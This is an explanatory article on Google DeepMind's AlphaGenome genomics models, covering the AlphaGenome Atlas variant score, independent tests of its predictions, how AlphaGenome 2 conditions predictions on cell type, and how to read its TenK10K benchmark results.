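| First AlphaGenome | 10 | Predicted changes in DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, transcription factor binding, histone marks, CAGE, PRO-cap, RNA level, RNA end points, splicing and contact maps |
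| AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model of protein changes | 1 | Likely harm from replacing one building block of a protein |
| Standard gene annotation | 3 | A new stop signal or shifted reading frame, a lost start signal, a lost stop signal |
| Alignments of many species | 2 | How little the position has changed in evolution |
| Type of variant | 2 | Whether it is an insertion or a deletion |

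The network multiplies each of the 16 biological inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight has two parts. One is the same for every variant, and the other depends on the variant's own combination of inputs:

raw score = sum of (fixed weight + variant-specific weight) × input + offsets.

Suppose a variant has a splicing input of 2 and a conservation input of 1, with fixed weights of 0.5 and 0.4. For this combination of inputs, the network gives splicing more weight than usual, adding 0.8 to the splicing weight and 0.1 to the conservation weight. Splicing then contributes 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and conservation 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, for a total of 3.1 before the offsets. Because the score is a sum, a user can see that splicing accounts for most of it. Google DeepMind publishes a similar breakdown for every variant, calculated by a somewhat more elaborate method, and averages the outputs of six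 networks to get the final raw score.

The developers labelled AVI's training variants by frequency, because damaging variants tend to stay rare. They did not use doctors' classifications of variants as harmful or harmless. They labelled variants with an estimated frequency below 0.1% in every ancestry group "impactful" and more frequent ones "neutral". To allow for differences in mutation rate, they balanced the two groups for the type of change and the DNA letters on either side.

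These labels are crude. Most rare variants are harmless and are rare because they arose recently, so the "impactful" group must include many variants with no effect. The common variants behind most GWAS associations are all labelled "neutral". AVI is therefore better suited to finding a rare variant with a large effect than to picking the causal variant out of a block of common ones.

The published score is a rank. If a share *p* of all single-letter changes score at least as high as a given variant, its AVI is −10 × log10(*p*), so 10 marks the top 10%, 20 the top 1% and 30 the top 0.1%. The top 0.1% still contains about nine million possible changes. An AVI of 20 does not mean a 99% chance of causing disease, although the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* describes a higher score as a higher chance of causing disease. The score also doesn't show which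 tissue a variant affects or the direction of the effect, because the developers reduced each modality to one number before combining them. Users who want either have to go back to the underlying predictions.

### What geneticists found with the Atlas

Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues at the Broad Institute used AVI to rank variants from unsolved cases of rare disease. They found a variant that earlier work had missed in *DNM1*, a gene linked to a severe form of epilepsy. The first AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which lengthens the protein. To check this, researchers altered 265 letters of the gene and measured the splicing of 796 variants in five cell lines. At separating the variants that disrupt splicing from the rest, the model's splicing score reached an auPRC of 0.943, and the two specialist models were almost level with it (SpliceAI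 at 0.940, Pangolin at 0.939). SpliceAI, which dates from 2019, would therefore have served just as well for a geneticist who already suspected a splicing fault in *DNM1*. AVI's advantage is that it ranks splicing faults alongside every other kind of effect, so geneticists don't need to suspect one beforehand.

Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to choose which rare variants to test together. A variant carried by a handful of people gives too little data to test alone, so geneticists test the rare variants in a region as a group. If most variants in the group have no effect, they dilute the effect of the few that do. Hawkes studied the levels of 2,028 blood proteins in up to 54,189 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and kept only the non-coding variants that the Atlas placed in the top 1%.

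One region near *PLA2G7* contained 526 rare variants, and the best test on all of them gave a P value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which missed the study's significance threshold. Filtering with JARVIS, an older score, left 33 variants and a P value of 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Filtering with AVI left four variants, and a simple test on those gave a P value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. Carriers of these four variants had protein levels 1.73 standard deviations lower. Across the whole study, the Atlas raised the number of independent non-coding associations by 22%.

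Switzerland Omics points out that such results confirm that the ranking is useful but do not confirm any predicted mechanism. The four variants near *PLA2G7* probably lower the protein's level, but the association would look the same if the model had predicted the wrong tissue or regulatory element. AVI's conservation inputs, which do not come from the first AlphaGenome, may also account for part of the ranking's success.

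Geneticists outside Google DeepMind mostly welcomed the Atlas. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute told Live Science that it "looks like a great resource" (*Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*). Live Science describes him as uninvolved, although Google DeepMind's announcement thanks a Greg Findlay for support and feedback. The geneticist Jonathan Sebat praised the Atlas in Scientific American (*New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*), but the same article calls it far less accurate than the AlphaFold Database. Žiga Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, described the Atlas in that article as a starting point.

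The reviewer at Switzerland Omics asked for a harder test, in which researchers choose variants of unknown effect, record the model's predictions and only then measure the results in suitable cells. The *DNM1* experiment came close to this but covered only one gene and one kind of effect. For a catalogue of nine billion changes, the reviewer wanted tests across many genes and mechanisms, comparing predicted and measured effects by direction, size and cell type. Google DeepMind states that it has not validated AlphaGenome for clinical use.

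### Whether one threshold fits the whole genome

Filtering by rank, as Hawkes did, assumes that scores from different places in the genome are comparable. A July 2026 preprint, *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, tested this assumption for the raw RNA scores of the first AlphaGenome. Its author, who has no connection with Google DeepMind, used the model to score all 20,549 variants from published reporter assays, in which researchers had made every possible single-letter change in 15 promoters and enhancers. The author then compared the spread of the predicted and measured effects at each element.

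The ratio of the two spreads ranged from 0.03 to 5.79 and fell with distance from the gene. If the scores were consistent, the ratio would be about the same everywhere. The table shows seven of the 15 elements. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects within each element.

| Gene | Distance of element from gene start, in letters | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Correlation |
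|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *FOXE1* | 328 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.1 is therefore negligible at the *HBB* promoter, where the typical predicted effect is about 0.69, but it is 12 times the typical predicted effect at the *SORT1* enhancer, which is 0.008. When the author pooled all the variants and ranked them by raw score, the auROC for identifying those with a measurable effect was about 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

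The preprint concludes that the model ranks variants well within an element and that users should rescale the scores locally. Its results support only part of this. The median correlation within an element is 0.19, and no element more than 9,000 letters from its gene has a correlation above 0.26. Rescaling raised the pooled auROC only to 0.59, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Much of the problem is that the scores correlate weakly with the reporter results, which rescaling cannot fix.

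The assay explains part of the shrinkage. A reporter places the enhancer right beside the test gene, which removes the distance that the model has to take into account. In the genome, an enhancer 120,000 letters away may be one of several that act on the gene, and a one-letter change in it should usually have a smaller effect than the reporter shows. The preprint can't establish how much smaller. Using enhancers silenced in their natural place, Avsec and colleagues had already found that the model underestimates very distant ones. The shrinkage is therefore probably real, but less extreme than a ratio of 0.03 suggests.

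Two of the author's choices in using the model probably lowered the correlations. The score for each variant was the largest effect on any of about 400 RNA tracks, whatever the tissue, while each assay used a single cell line. The author also queried FOLD_0, apparently one of the four models trained on part of the genome, instead of the distilled student.

The preprint's best-known variant is C228T, a *TERT* promoter mutation that is the most common non-coding driver of human cancers. It had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in brain tumour cells. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly but ranked the variant 14th, which the author presents as a failure. A laboratory that followed up the model's top 20 variants would still have found it.

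Google DeepMind had never offered a score cutoff above which a variant would count as disease-causing. When a user of its forum asked for one in September 2025, a team member replied, "We do not have a recommended cutoff," and added that calibration might differ between classes of variants and between modalities. The preprint's results fit that answer. In a separate check on 4,800 control variants, the spread of the model's RNA scores fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its accessibility scores only halved. A single cutoff would discard nearly all distant variants if applied to RNA scores but keep many of them if applied to accessibility scores.

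The developers' answer is sound but leaves users to set their own threshold. Geneticists choosing a few variants from thousands will need one, and the safest is probably based on the scores of harmless variants at a similar distance from the same gene. AVI ranks variants for them, but it uses the first AlphaGenome's RNA predictions as an input and may inherit their bias against distant enhancers.

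The author also found that the service can return a score for the wrong position without warning. Older papers give the position of C228T in a previous version of the reference genome, 115 letters from its position in the current version. When the author entered the old position, the service accepted a reference letter that does not match the genome at that position and returned a score. Users who copy positions from the literature should check the reference letter first.

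### Reporter assays and edited cells

A reporter study of variants linked to severe COVID-19 also found little agreement with the first AlphaGenome. In *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*, Weykopf, Bickmore and colleagues (2026) tested 4,894 variants that GWAS had linked to severe disease. They made a 170-letter piece of DNA for each of the two versions of a variant, and put the pieces into a lung cancer cell line on small rings of DNA separate from the chromosomes. The cell makes more RNA from a piece that acts as an enhancer. At least one version was active for 166 variants, and the two versions differed in activity for 29 of these. The RNA changes predicted by AlphaGenome had an auROC of 0.52 against the reporter results, where guessing scores 0.50.

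The figure is imprecise because there are so few positive variants. If it rests on the 29, chance alone could move it by about 0.1 in either direction. The more serious problem is that the reporter results also agree poorly with other evidence. Only six of the 29 variants lie in DNA that is open or carries active histone marks in the same cells. The 29 did not have higher fine-mapping probabilities than other variants, and overall their effects did not match the direction of lung eQTLs more often than expected. Weykopf and colleagues also could not fully reproduce an earlier study in the same cell line, which had reported two variants whose versions differed in activity. Neither variant met all of their criteria.

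The first AlphaGenome also predicts something different from what the reporter assay measures. Its RNA score is for a real gene, with its own promoter and surroundings, while the assay measures what 170 letters of DNA can do on their own. GenomicsxAI's *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data* notes that massively parallel reporter assays (MPRAs), which test thousands of sequences at once, don't resemble the genome on which these models trained. The usual remedy is to train an extra layer on reporter data or to use a modality closer to what the reporter measures. The first AlphaGenome's tracks predicted mutation effects moderately well in BEND 2.0's reporter data, so the model does contain relevant information. The COVID-19 result suggests that predicted RNA is a poor way to forecast a reporter assay, but it provides little evidence about which of the 4,894 variants affect the disease.

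Editing the DNA of living cells avoids this mismatch because the variant stays in its natural place. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study *RHD*, the gene that determines whether a person's blood is Rh-positive or Rh-negative. Up to a quarter of 2,493 Rh-negative donors in China had non-coding changes instead of coding ones, mostly changes that affect splicing.

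The team scored variants within the *RHD* gene and up to 10,000 letters on either side of it, using the model's predictions for K562, a leukaemia cell line that makes the RhD protein. They chose two sites 12 letters apart, one with a strongly negative score and one with a score close to zero. They altered each site in K562 cells with a base editor, an enzyme that changes single letters without cutting through the DNA. They measured *RHD* RNA three days later and used a fluorescent antibody to measure the protein on the cell surface. Editing the site with the strongly negative score lowered both, while editing the other site had a much smaller effect.

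The prediction was right in the gene's natural setting and at the protein level, which no reporter assay can show. But two sites are far too few to estimate how often the model is right. The editor also changed other letters near the high-scoring site. The model predicted that all of these changes would lower expression too, so the experiment confirms their combined effect, not the effect of the chosen letter alone. The conditions also favoured the model, because K562 is one of the most heavily studied cell lines and both sites are close to the gene, where the model's RNA predictions are strongest.

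## How AlphaGenome 2 works

The first AlphaGenome predicts all of its tracks in one run. In Google DeepMind's tutorial for that model, *Quick start*, one request about the variant near *APOL4* returns 24,679 scores, one for each of 37 genes in each of 667 RNA-seq tracks. AlphaGenome 2 predicts for one condition at a time, which the user enters along with the DNA. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시*, Google DeepMind considers the older approach efficient but thinks it spread the network's capacity too thinly over thousands of outputs to capture small differences between related cell types.

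### Inputs and outputs

AlphaGenome 2 takes up to 1,048,576 letters of DNA, a species (human or mouse) and a condition as input. It accepts the same four DNA lengths as the first AlphaGenome, the shortest being 16,384 letters, and Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommend the longest for accuracy. The user can pick the condition from a catalogue of reference conditions, which are tissues, cell lines and cell types, or supply RNA measurements from single cells, which the software converts into a condition.

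Most outputs are tracks with a value for each letter or each 128-letter bin. Contact maps and splice junctions are tables of pairs, as in the first AlphaGenome. Single-cell gene expression is new and consists of one number per gene, in counts per million (how many of every million RNA molecules counted come from that gene). DNA methylation is also new to the AlphaGenome models, although Corgi already predicted it. The table shows how many human conditions have measured data for each output, according to Google DeepMind.

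| Output | Conditions, first AlphaGenome | Conditions, AlphaGenome 2 | Tracks, AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell gene expression | None | 1,943 | 5,028 |
| Bulk RNA-seq | 285 | 306 | 738 |
| CAGE | 264 | 268 | 550 |
| PRO-cap | 6 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Single-cell ATAC-seq | None | 704 | 731 |
| Bulk ATAC-seq | 167 | 178 | 179 |
| DNase-seq | 305 | 330 | 385 |
| Histone marks | 219 | 221 | 1,183 |
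| Transcription factor binding | 163 | 181 | 1,709 |
| DNA methylation | None | 185 | 190 |
| Splice sites | Same for all conditions | 227 | 1,135 |
| Splice site usage | 282 | 227 | 560 |
| Splice junctions | 282 | 227 | 280 |
| Contact maps | 12 | 73 | 73 |

AlphaGenome 2 has 12,741 tracks, compared with 5,930 in the first AlphaGenome. Single-cell data, methylation and splice sites account for all the increase. The number of cell types therefore grew much faster than the amount of data on each one. Nearly 2,000 conditions have single-cell expression data, but only 221 have any histone mark data, and the number with splicing data fell from 282 to 227.

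The first AlphaGenome gave each DNA letter one probability of being a splice site, whatever the tissue. AlphaGenome 2 improves on this by giving a separate probability for each condition, so it can predict that brain cells splice at a site that liver cells don't use.

AlphaGenome 2 also separates differences between cells from differences between laboratory methods. Each output has a fixed set of channels, most of which represent technical versions of the same assay. Single-cell expression, for example, has separate channels for each sequencing chemistry and for whole cells and isolated nuclei. A track is one channel in one condition. If a study of nuclei finds less of some RNA than a study of whole cells, the model can learn the gap as a difference between channels rather than between conditions.

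### How the condition changes the network

AlphaGenome 2 keeps the first model's encoder, transformer and decoder, but the condition now adjusts the calculation inside all three.

Each reference condition is an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers in the same way as the network's other weights, so that they help predict the measurements for that condition. The individual numbers need not have a biological meaning, unlike Corgi's list of regulator levels, from which a geneticist can see which transcription factors a cell contains.

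The network adds a second learned list for the species and passes the sum, *c*, to every convolution block and every transformer block. Each block first normalises its features, which puts them on a standard range, and then applies the formula

new feature = scale(*c*) × norm(feature) + shift(*c*).

This is FiLM, the method Corgi uses, applied to normalised features. *AlphaGenome 2 출시* reproduces the exact calculation from the technical report:

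scale(*c*) = tanh(W × g(*c*) + k)

shift(*c*) = V × g(*c*) + m

Here g multiplies each number in *c* by a learned weight, adds another learned number and applies the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Each layer has its own learned W, V, k and m. They are needed because *c* has only 256 numbers, while a layer with 1,536 features (the width of the first AlphaGenome's transformer) needs a scale and a shift for each feature, or 3,072 numbers. Each feature's scale and shift are the same at every position in the DNA.

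Because tanh always gives a result between −1 and 1, a conditioning layer's scale can shrink a feature, switch it off or reverse its sign, but cannot enlarge it. The next layer can compensate by multiplying the feature by a large weight in all conditions. The ratio between conditions makes a prediction specific to a cell type. For example, a scale of 0.9 in one cell type and 0.01 in another makes the feature 90 times as strong in the first.

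Before training, the developers set W and V to almost zero and k to 1. Every feature then has a scale of tanh(1), about 0.76, in every condition, so AlphaGenome 2 starts as an unconditioned model. During training, it learns to treat cell types differently only if this reduces the error.

The developers also replaced the first model's batch normalisation, which standardises features using averages over many training sequences. The new methods use only the sequence being processed. This probably suits a conditioned model better, because averages over many sequences could mix features from different cell types. AlphaGenome 2 also builds the grid that describes pairs of 2,048-letter stretches using rotary position encoding, a standard method in language models, instead of a learned encoding of the distance between positions.

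The main test of a single component varied where the conditioning layers were placed. Most of the gain came from conditioning the transformer and encoder. This supports Google DeepMind's explanation that capacity was the problem, but it does not show how much of AlphaGenome 2's overall improvement comes from conditioning, because the training data also changed. Gayoso and colleagues attribute the improvement to both changes together.

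Early conditioning makes searches across many conditions take more computation. Even the first layers of AlphaGenome 2 give different results in different conditions, so the model must process the DNA again for each one, whereas a late-conditioned network could process it once and reuse the result for every cell type. Scoring one variant in all 306 conditions with bulk RNA-seq takes 306 separate predictions for each version of the sequence, although users can submit them in batches. Google DeepMind still recommends the first AlphaGenome for scoring a variant in all tissues and cell types at once.

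### A motif that matters in only one cell type

An example shows how the formula makes a variant's effect depend on the cell. Suppose an enhancer contains a motif for PU.1, a transcription factor found in macrophages but not in neurons. One feature in an early layer measures how well the DNA matches this motif. Its normalised value is 2 at the enhancer, and a variant that destroys the motif reduces it to 0.

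In a simplified example, the condition is a single number, 3 for a macrophage and −3 for a neuron, and g applies only GELU. Training has set W to 1, and k, V and m to 0. The rest of the network computes predicted accessibility as 10 + 20 × feature.

| Step | Macrophage | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, *c* | 3 | −3 |
| g(*c*), after GELU | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Scale, tanh(g(*c*)) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature with the motif intact | 1.0 × 2 = 2 | 0.0 × 2 = 0 |
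| Feature with the motif destroyed | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 0.0 × 0 = 0 |
| Accessibility with the motif intact | 50 | 10 |
| Accessibility with the motif destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Variant effect, log2(ALT / REF) | −2.32 | 0 |

Both columns use the same DNA and network weights. Only the condition differs, and in the neuron it removes the motif from the calculation before later layers can combine it with other features.

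A shift of 0.5 in macrophages, by contrast, would raise the feature by 0.5 at every position, whether or not the DNA there contains the motif. With the simple formula above, this would raise predicted accessibility by 10 for both versions of the sequence. A shift can also remove a motif's effect if a later layer discards negative values. For example, with a scale of 1 and a shift of −3, the feature falls from 2 to −1 and is discarded.

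The network has to learn from the measured tracks that DNA with PU.1 motifs tends to be open in macrophages and closed in neurons, because it isn't given a list of the transcription factors in a macrophage. If two transcription factors always occur in the same cells, the network may learn that their motifs matter there without learning which factor binds which motif.

The researcher uses the same condition for both versions of the sequence, so the score covers only the variant's direct effects on DNA within the million-letter window. If a variant switched off the gene for PU.1, AlphaGenome 2 could predict the loss of PU.1 RNA. But the condition would still describe a cell that contains PU.1, so the model would not predict the later changes at the thousands of enhancers that depend on PU.1.

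### The training data

Google DeepMind trained the first AlphaGenome only on bulk assays. For AlphaGenome 2, Gayoso and colleagues added 3,977 pseudobulk tracks of single-cell RNA-seq and ATAC-seq from 36 human and mouse studies. The documentation lists 5,759 single-cell tracks for humans alone, but that figure counts each expression track twice, once per DNA strand. Counting them once gives 2,514 expression tracks and 731 accessibility tracks, or 3,245 in all. The other 732 of the paper's 3,977 tracks would then come from mice.

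The methylation data cover 185 conditions and come from both bulk sequencing and single-cell measurements. The documentation lists 190 tracks for these conditions, so only about five have both types of data.

The developers gave every bulk sample and pseudobulk a standard identifier for its tissue, cell line or cell type, and grouped all the data with the same identifier into one reference condition. For example, if one laboratory measured histone marks in purified T cells and another measured RNA in single T cells, both datasets help to set the same 256 numbers. Many of the 36 single-cell studies measured both RNA and accessibility, which linked these measurements within the same cell types. Some reference conditions combine a tissue with a cell type, so the same cell type can have different embeddings in different organs.

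This grouping also discards information, because one embedding represents people of different ages and health, and cells in different states. AlphaGenome 2 accepts cell states as conditions, but its reference catalogue consists of tissues, cell lines and cell types. To get predictions for a finer state, such as cells soon after a vaccination, a researcher normally has to supply measurements from cells in that state.

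AlphaGenome 2 was trained on 107 million human single-cell RNA profiles from CELLxGENE, a public repository, and from human studies in the developers' own collection. The profiles cover 68 tissues, according to a Google DeepMind figure given in 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a Chinese news report. The number of profiles is a poor measure of how much the model learned about DNA, because they enter as individual cells only in the last stage of training, when the part of the network that processes DNA no longer changes. That part learned gene regulation from the bulk tracks, the pseudobulks and the methylation data.

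### Pre-training, refinement and distillation

Training has four stages. In pre-training, the developers train eight copies of AlphaGenome 2 on the human and mouse reference genomes, each starting from different random weights. Each copy learns its network weights and the embeddings of the reference conditions together. The developers can compare predictions only with existing measurements, so a condition that has only RNA data gets its embedding from that data.

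In the refinement stage, the developers freeze most of each network and continue to train only the condition embeddings and the conditioning layers. This probably helps most with conditions that have little data. During pre-training, the shared weights change at every step, but the embedding of a rare cell type changes only when data from that type come up. By the end, the embedding may still be tuned to an earlier version of the network. Refinement lets it adjust to the current version without disturbing what the network has learned about DNA. The embeddings are a tiny part of the model. Those for the 1,943 conditions with single-cell expression total about half a million numbers, whereas the first AlphaGenome had about 450 million parameters.

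The eight refined models are then distilled into a single student model, which learns to match their predictions on randomly mutated sequences, as with the first AlphaGenome. Because the teacher models now also take a condition as input, the student can learn how a mutation's effect differs between cell types.

The first AlphaGenome had 64 teachers, so an average of eight cancels fewer random errors. If each teacher had a typical error of 1, independent of the others, the error would be about 0.35 for the average of eight and 0.13 for the average of 64. The practical difference is probably smaller, because real teachers share many of their errors. Using eight teachers takes much less computing, because each is a full-sized model that the developers have to train from scratch.

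### The cell encoder

The student can make predictions for any reference condition, but a newly discovered cell state has no embedding in the catalogue. The fourth stage, post-training, adds a way to calculate an embedding from the RNA of single cells, without fine-tuning.

It relies on an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a cell's RNA profile into a short list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the profile from that list. The list is far too short to store each gene's value separately, so the encoder must capture patterns that many genes share, such as the set of genes active together in macrophages. Random gaps in one cell's data follow no such pattern, so the encoder largely discards them.

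AlphaGenome 2's cell encoder produces an embedding of 256 numbers, the same length as the embedding of a reference condition, but the numbers have different meanings. The autoencoder learned its embeddings to reconstruct RNA profiles, whereas pre-training set the reference embeddings to control a DNA network. A small two-layer network, the adapter, converts the first kind of embedding into the second. Gayoso and colleagues freeze the distilled model during post-training, so the cell's embedding has to fit the conditions that the DNA network already uses.

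The model can make predictions for an unfamiliar cell without changing its weights. In the earlier example, suppose a researcher supplies blood progenitors that are starting to turn into macrophages, and the encoder and adapter place them at 0.5, between the neuron at −3 and the macrophage at 3. GELU turns 0.5 into 0.35, and tanh(0.35) gives a scale of 0.33. The motif feature becomes 0.67, and predicted accessibility is 23.3. Destroying the motif lowers accessibility to 10, so the variant effect is −1.22, about half the effect in a macrophage.

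A researcher can supply up to 256 human cells per request, and the model makes one prediction for the state they represent. There is no mouse version. With cells as input, the model can also give a single denoised expression value for each gene, without separate channels for each laboratory method.

Scooby also accepts cell embeddings, but its developers have to calculate them for a particular dataset and train the model on that dataset. AlphaGenome 2's encoder has already processed cells from a large share of the public atlases, so researchers can apply it directly to a new study. However, the model does not adapt to the new data, and Google DeepMind warns that it may fail to capture the variation in data that differ substantially from its training data. In the example, an embedding of 0.5 lies between conditions the network has learned, but an embedding of 40 would produce scales and shifts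 that were never tested during training.

The encoder also depends entirely on RNA, so two groups of cells with nearly the same RNA but different chromatin would receive nearly the same embedding and nearly the same predictions. This could matter for cells that have opened the enhancers for a later response but have not yet switched on the genes.

### Predicting assays that nobody has run

The first AlphaGenome had separate output weights for each measured pairing of an assay and a tissue, such as H3K27ac in liver. AlphaGenome 2 uses the same H3K27ac weights in every condition, and the condition determines the features the network applies them to.

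Suppose that laboratories have measured the following combinations:

| Condition | RNA | Accessibility | H3K27ac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Macrophage | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Neuron | Measured | Measured | Not measured |

The network uses the liver and macrophage data to learn how active enhancers relate to H3K27ac, and the neuron's RNA and accessibility data to learn which motifs and enhancers are active in neurons. It combines the two to predict H3K27ac in neurons, even though training never included H3K27ac data for neurons. Corgi fills in missing assays on the same principle.

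AlphaGenome 2 predicts every channel of the requested output and gives each track one of three labels. "Observed" means the track was in the training data. "Imputed, supported" means no laboratory data were available for the track, but the model can infer it from another modality measured in the same condition. "Imputed, exploratory" covers predictions that Google DeepMind has not benchmarked and tells users to treat as hypotheses. An observed track is still a prediction, and its label does not guarantee its accuracy.

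Most of the possible tracks are imputed. Transcription factor binding has 911 channels, and pairing them with just the 1,943 conditions that have single-cell expression data would give about 1.8 million combinations. Laboratories have supplied 1,709 human binding tracks, fewer than one in a thousand of those combinations. For histone marks, which have 43 channels, they have supplied about 1.4%.

These counts also suggest that histone marks are much safer to impute than transcription factor binding. The human data cover 30 histone marks, averaging 39 tracks each, so the network has many examples of how a mark changes from one cell type to another. They also cover 772 transcription factors, but with an average of only about two tracks each, and many factors probably have just one. For a factor measured in only one cell line, the network has no example of how binding differs in other cells.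 It can learn the factor's motif and predict binding wherever that motif lies in open DNA, but this fails in cells that do not make the factor.

Splicing is similarly difficult because the single-cell expression data do not show it. Only 227 conditions have measured splicing data, and Google DeepMind recommends scoring splicing variants in conditions with observed splicing or full-length RNA-seq. A researcher studying splicing in a rare type of neuron may therefore get a more reliable prediction from the nearest brain tissue than from the cell type itself.

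The catalogue can make coverage look better than it is, because it shows only the best label among the channels for each condition and output. If laboratories have measured one transcription factor in a cell line, the catalogue lists that cell line as "observed" for transcription factor binding, even if the other 910 channels are imputed. To find out whether a particular track is observed or imputed, users have to check that track's own label.

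## AlphaGenome 2's benchmark results against the first model and its rivals

AlphaGenome 2's most widely reported result comes from TenK10K, a project that sequences people's genomes and measures the RNA in their individual blood cells. In the test, a model has to identify the variants that change a gene's expression across 28 types of immune cell. With the threshold set so that 90% of the reported variants were correct, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the variants thought to be causal, according to *AlphaGenome 2 출시*. The first AlphaGenome, fine-tuned on single-cell data, found 16%. Google DeepMind's own researchers ran this and the other AlphaGenome 2 tests described below.

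### The TenK10K test

TenK10K's first phase combined RNA from more than five million blood cells with the whole genomes of about 1,900 donors. That is roughly 2,600 cells per donor, so a cell type that makes up 1% of the sample contributes about 26 cells from each person. RNA counts from so few cells are noisy, so an eQTL study of such a cell type can detect only fairly large effects. The list of known eQTLs is therefore probably longer and more reliable for common immune cells than for rare ones.

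The correct answers come from fine-mapping. AlphaGenome 2's training data contained no such answers, so the model could not have memorised which variants are eQTLs.

For a test with 1,000 putatively causal variants, the published percentages work out as follows.

| Out of 1,000 putatively causal variants | AlphaGenome 2 | First AlphaGenome, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 300 | 160 |
| Missed | 700 | 840 |
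| Controls wrongly reported | 33 | 18 |
| Total reported | 333 | 178 |

AlphaGenome 2's list contains more false positives because it is longer, but the share of false positives is the same, one in ten. A laboratory that could test only 178 variants would take the top 178 from AlphaGenome 2's list, and probably more than 90% of those would be correct.

Gayoso and colleagues describe the gain as a doubling, though the factor is about 1.9. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 200 causal variants in the test, the standard error of the 14-percentage-point difference would be about 4 points.

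AlphaGenome 2's gain is on a task where the first AlphaGenome was weak. Without extra training, the first model only roughly matched Borzoi at separating causal GTEx eQTLs from controls.

Fine-tuning made the first AlphaGenome a stronger baseline than the version Google DeepMind released, which has no single-cell outputs. Both models had learned from single-cell data, so access to it can't by itself explain AlphaGenome 2's lead. The amount of data, the conditioning and the other changes to the network could all have contributed. As with scooby, fine-tuning only the last layers of the first AlphaGenome would probably have lowered its score and widened the gap.

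### The direction of an effect

Google DeepMind reported a second pair of figures for TenK10K, 43% for AlphaGenome 2 and 23% for the fine-tuned first model. News reports disagree about what these figures measure. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) calls them "directional gene effects". 文婷's *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (2026) says they measure the ability to judge whether a variant strengthens or weakens a gene's activity. Лищук's *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* (2026) refers to "direct" gene effects, probably a mistranslation of "directional".

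The figures are probably the share of eQTLs for which a model can predict the direction of the effect at some fixed, high accuracy. They can hardly be the plain share of directions that each model got right, because a gene's expression can only rise or fall, so guessing would be right about half the time, and both models scored below that. Avsec and colleagues used such a fixed-accuracy measure for the first AlphaGenome, which covered 41% of GTEx eQTLs at a threshold where 90% of its predicted directions were right.

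If TenK10K's figures use the same 90% threshold, AlphaGenome 2 would predict a direction for 430 out of 1,000 eQTLs and get 387 right, while the fine-tuned first model would predict a direction for 230 and get 207 right. Both models would also score the remaining variants, but the signs of those scores would be less reliable.

On this reading, the first AlphaGenome covered 41% of eQTLs in bulk tissue but only 23% in single immune cell types, and AlphaGenome 2 raised the immune-cell figure to about the first model's level in bulk tissue. The two tests use different variants, so the comparison is rough. The gap between them fits the general pattern that effects in particular cell types are harder to predict and measure than effects in whole tissues.

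Predicting a direction is easier than finding the causal variant, which may be why 43% is higher than 30%. The direction test starts from variants that fine-mapping has already identified, and the model only has to choose between two answers. To find the causal variant, the model has to give it a larger score than nearly all the controls.

### How far the 90% carries over to other variants

The 90% precision depends on the ratio of controls to causal variants in the test. If the test had nine controls for each causal variant, as TraitGym does, it would have 9,000 controls, and AlphaGenome 2's 33 false positives would be about 0.37% of them.

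A geneticist studying a GWAS association may face a block of 50 variants, only one of them causal. Across 1,000 such blocks, 49,000 variants would be harmless. If AlphaGenome 2 performed as well as in the test, the same threshold would still find 300 causal variants, but it would also flag about 180 harmless ones (0.37% of the 49,000), and precision would fall to 62%. The fine-tuned first AlphaGenome's precision would also fall to 62%, with 160 causal variants and 97 false alarms. AlphaGenome 2 would still find more causal variants, but neither model would reach 90% precision.

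Users also have to choose a threshold themselves. Researchers running a benchmark can adjust the threshold until nine in ten reported variants are correct, because they have the answers, but a geneticist with a new list of variants has no answers to check against. For the first AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind provides quantile scores, which compare a variant's score with those of common variants. A quantile of 0.99 means the variant scores higher than 99% of common variants. AlphaGenome 2 provides only raw scores, though users can build a similar scale by scoring a set of common variants themselves in the same condition.

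### The 70% of variants that AlphaGenome 2 misses

At this threshold, AlphaGenome 2 misses 70% of the putatively causal variants. Errors in fine-mapping probably explain only a small part of this. If each of the 1,000 variants has a 90% probability of being causal, and those probabilities are accurate, about 100 are not causal. Even if all 100 were among the 700 misses, AlphaGenome 2 would still have missed 600 of the 900 causal variants, and its recall would rise only from 30% to 33%. If fine-mapping were wrong about a quarter of the variants, recall would be at most 40%.

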